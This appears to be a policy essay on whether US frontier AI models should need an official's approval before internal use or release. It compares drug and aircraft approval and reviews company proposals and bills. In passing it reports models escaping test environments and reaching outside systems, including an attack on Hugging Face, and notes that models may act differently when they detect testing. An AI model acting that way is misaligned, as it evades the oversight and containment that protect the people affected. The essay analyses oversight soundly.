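In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, compared the vetting of AI models to the approval of drugs by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The comparison is useful partly because American law did not always require the FDA to approve a new drug before it was sold. Under a 1938 law, a company's application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling its distributor that the application was incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it.

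The FDA can now stop a new drug at two points. A company that wants to test a drug on people sends the FDA its plans and may begin after 30 days unless the agency stops it. A separate ethics board must approve the trial, and volunteers must give informed consent. When the company later applies to sell the drug, FDA staff review the trial data and weigh the benefits against the risks. The agency aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, but the drug is not approved automatically if the review runs late. An FDA official signs the approval, and the agency can withdraw it if new dangers emerge.

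A drug has a stated use and dose, but a frontier model has neither. A model also faces attackers who look for ways around its safeguards, and a disease is not an adversary of that kind. Hassett's comparison is therefore a better guide to who should decide, and when, than to what the tests should be.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly passengers in it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's own employees to do some of the checking. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

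The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but a key safety analysis sent to the FAA still gave the 0.6-degree limit. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

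The FAA had the legal power to reject the Boeing 737 MAX, and it decided to approve it. That review failed because FAA officials relied on an outdated description, and most of the people who knew it was outdated worked for Boeing. Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers in 2020. An AI authority that relied on evaluators chosen and paid by developers would run a similar risk, particularly since a company can change a model's safeguards in an afternoon.

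### What the AI companies want

Licensing was a respectable idea in the industry in 2023. That May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing by an independent body. Congress enacted neither proposal.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes much less. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, including their safeguards and "the resulting risk profile of the deployed system". It could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would then publish the findings and its response, and decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

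The blueprint would give the government a much better account of the risk than voluntary testing does, and a company would find it embarrassing to publish a bad evaluation and carry on. But the developer would still be the only one who had to sign off on a release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, accepts that the blueprint avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. However, Khan objects that publishing a warning doesn't prevent the disaster, and that the deadline rule would make the system weakest when CAISI was busiest.

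Anthropic went further eight days later. Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's *Advanced AI Framework*, published by Anthropic (2026) at the same time, covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. One of its options would let an agency seek a ban on further releases in four situations:

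- the company hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the outside evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

This is a real power to refuse, but the agency would not have to approve each release. Under a further option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", officials couldn't act on their own assessment of the risk. If the company and its evaluator both judged a model safe and the agency's scientists disagreed, the model would stay on sale. That protects companies from arbitrary officials, but it leaves the most important judgement to the company and its evaluator.

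In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

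Anthropic said the draft represented its June proposals, but the draft's test of "imminent" risk is harder to meet than the proposals' test of "significant" risk. A model that could help someone build a pathogen over the next two years might pose a significant risk without posing an imminent one. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

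### The voluntary route

Ball and Frazier want testing before release to stay voluntary. Under their plan, CAISI would test the model and pass any warning to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could use an existing emergency fund to help states, cities and businesses repair their systems.

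The plan needs no new law, and it would do some good even if a company ignored every warning. But the only official signature it involves is the CISA director's, which would release money for defence. No one in government would sign off on the model. Ball and Frazier add that a voluntary system is the arrangement most likely to prevent a mandatory one. That gives companies a reason to take part, but it doesn't show that voluntary testing is enough.

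### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a draft that gave no agency a veto over release, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted in June. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, was stronger. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes an emergency power over a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

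The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If the verifier found the safeguards inadequate but the danger not yet imminent, no official described in the summary would have the power to stop the release.

Two newer bills would require more. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a full draft about two weeks later, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with a revised FRONTIER Act. MONITOR would create a licensing system that requires approval before release. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before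 internal or external use, and give the commerce secretary an emergency power to block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, but the emergency power would apply almost immediately.

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders put forward in September (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on advanced AI. Companies would have to give the department's secretary access to all their digital and physical infrastructure, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026).

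| Proposal | Who would sign | Evidence | Release without an official's approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Frazier | The developer | Voluntary CAISI tests | Yes |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | Mandatory CAISI evaluation | Yes |
| Anthropic's June framework | The developer, unless an agency or court intervenes | Company reports and an independent review | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer, unless the commerce secretary intervenes | Reports from the company and its verifier | Yes |
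| SAFE AI Act | Probably the developer, subject to the commerce secretary's power to block | Tests by government evaluators against federal standards | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Tests by independent verifiers | No |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | The secretary of a new department | Full access to the company | No, and work on advanced models would need a permit too |

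Only the last two of these clearly create an external approving authority, and neither is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have a majority, but moderate members may not support the stricter bills, and President Trump could veto them.

### Can an official judge the risk?

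Critics of approval often start with the difficulty of measuring risk. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's blueprint never defines the "severe risk" it is meant to prevent. Without a way to measure these risks, an official might approve or refuse a model based on how familiar it looked.

The company faces the same uncertainty, though, and releases the model anyway. The FAA can require that catastrophic failures be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours because it has decades of accident data. The FDA has no such threshold for drugs and weighs each case. AI is closer to the FDA's situation, and with both agencies the public at least knows who made the judgement.

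The wording of the standard still matters. The FRONTIER Act's test, that benefits should outweigh catastrophic risk, would allow some unacceptable releases. The Larkfield model in the last section had an expected harm of $500 million. With $10 billion in benefits, it would pass even if Larkfield had refused to buy the $100 million safeguard that would have removed the danger. A better standard would also require companies to adopt every reasonable safeguard, as military engineers must.

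A related objection is that no test can establish that a model is safe. This is true, and drug trials can't establish that a drug is safe either. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The problem is more serious for AI, because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In both cases, an approver has to decide whether to accept a risk that the tests have only partly described. When there is little evidence, it can approve a more limited release, such as access for 20 known organisations for a month. Access to a model can't be limited this way once its weights are published, so a company that wants to publish them should have to meet a higher standard.

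### Staff and speed

An authority would compete with far better-paying companies for a few hundred specialists. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have given CAISI about $100 million a year, and Khan expects salaries to strain that budget more than computing power will. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the July bill did too little to set up the office that would carry it out.

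Khan counts roughly five companies that build frontier models, which limits the work an approving authority would have to do. Khan suggests that government staff could assess these companies directly, which might be quicker than building a private industry of certified assessors. The FAA's experience supports that advice, since the agency relied on Boeing partly because it lacked engineers of its own.

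Delay is the better argument against closely copying drug approval. With the leading US companies only a few months apart, a ten-month review could outlast a model's time at the frontier. A hospital that could have used the model to find flaws in its software would also stay exposed during the review. An approval process for AI would therefore have to take weeks rather than months.

Officials may miss a short deadline. OpenAI's blueprint would then let the company go ahead, which would give the agency's opponents a good reason to underfund it. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Congress could also let the company ask a court to order a decision, without treating silence as approval.

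### Capture, favouritism and false comfort

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. An AI authority would have to hire people from the AI companies, and some of them would hope to go back. The companies would also help write the tests. Khan writes, "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." Anthropic's framework proposes partial remedies, including a common fund to pay evaluators, random assignment of evaluators to companies, and a waiting period before evaluators take jobs with developers.

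Capture can also hurt small companies, because a large developer can afford a slow and expensive process that would ruin a start-up. Revenue thresholds reduce this problem but also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so a threshold based on what the model can do would be better.

Critics also worry about political misuse, and the June order against Anthropic gave them reason to. A licensing law would give officials a permanent version of the power used in that order. China's system shows that officials could use such a power to control speech.

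But the United States already faces much of this danger without the benefits of a law. Heath argues that the June order on voluntary reviews is also meant to avoid accountability in the courts. A statute could limit officials to listed risks, make them give written reasons and hold all companies to the same tests. The FRONTIER Act would put the burden of justifying an emergency order on the commerce secretary and make that procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. An official determined to punish a company might still cite a different reason, such as diversion to a foreign army, so the courts would have to examine whether the stated reason was the real one.

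Finally, a developer might do just enough to win approval and then tell an injured person that the government had cleared the model. The Supreme Court has ruled both ways in similar cases. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a medical device barred many claims under state law, but a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not stop a patient from suing over an inadequate warning. Congress can write the *Wyeth* rule into the law for AI. It may meet little resistance, because Anthropic's framework rejects immunity for companies that comply, and OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors".

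### Training, internal use or release

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing or internal use. An approval check at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face and the other organisations affected.

These incidents changed the debate in Congress. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill, prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack, that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains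 that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments".

The companies' June proposals predate the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and are poorly suited to incidents like it. OpenAI's blueprint would require reports of serious incidents only for deployed models. Anthropic's definition of a reportable loss of control requires a death or injury, as California's does.

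| Gate | What an official could examine | Harm it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, planned computing power, results from earlier models | Theft of the model, or the creation of abilities nobody can control | Nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do |
| Before internal use | Early test results, isolation from the internet, monitoring | Escapes during tests, unsafe automated research | Companies produce many versions, and some testing must come first |
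| Before release | The finished model, its safeguards and its intended users | Misuse by customers, accidents in ordinary use | Too late for anyone harmed during testing |

A gate at training comes early enough to prevent any harm from the model, but the official would have the least evidence for the decision. Refusing would mean giving up a model's benefits because of dangers it might not have. This gate makes the most sense for someone who believes, as the sponsors of the Ban Superintelligence Act do, that certain models shouldn't exist at all.

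The approval requirement for internal use is the hardest to design. A company can't show what a model does without running it, and an official who had to approve every experiment would either stop the research or start approving requests without reading them. The FDA doesn't approve each dose in a drug trial, but it can stop the trial before it starts if the plan is unsafe. An AI authority could likewise approve a company's plan for containment and monitoring, then require new approval if a model showed markedly greater abilities or the company wanted to connect it to the internet.

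That might not have protected Hugging Face, since an official might have trusted OpenAI's mechanism for keeping the model off the web. But someone outside the company would have had a reason to ask whether anyone had let the model attack the mechanism first.

Approval before release is still necessary because release exposes far more people to the model, and the safeguards that protect the public may not be ready earlier. The best arrangement is therefore two approvals, one of the containment plan before internal use and one of the finished model before release. For training, developers would probably only need to notify the authority and meet a security standard, at least until officials have better evidence about which training runs are dangerous. Among current bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this, since it would require tests before both internal and external use.

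### A specification

A law that created a real external acceptor would need seven provisions.

1. Legal power. A company may not start internal use or release a covered model without written approval. Fines rise with worldwide revenue, so that a large company can't treat them as a cost of business.
2. A written risk statement. The company describes the version, its safeguards, who will use it, what the tests found and what nobody has tested. It adds up the separate risks. The authority's own staff check the claims that matter most, and any substantial change requires a new statement.
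3. A deadline. The authority has 30 days and may extend this once, with reasons. After that the company can ask a court to order a decision, but silence never counts as approval.
4. A named decider. One official signs, accepts the remaining risk in writing and publishes the reasons, apart from details that would help an attacker. The signature doesn't protect the company from lawsuits.
5. An appeal. The company can challenge a refusal before an independent judge within weeks. The model stays off the market until the judge rules.
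6. Withdrawal. The official can suspend an approval on new evidence, with a written finding that expires unless renewed. Hospitals and other essential users get time to switch where the danger allows it. Every approval lapses after a year, so that old risks don't sit in a database as the Osprey's did.
7. A voice for those exposed. A public advocate, independent of the authority and the companies, reads the full risk statement and can appeal against an approval. For the most serious risks the advocate must formally agree before the official signs, as the users' representative must in the US military.
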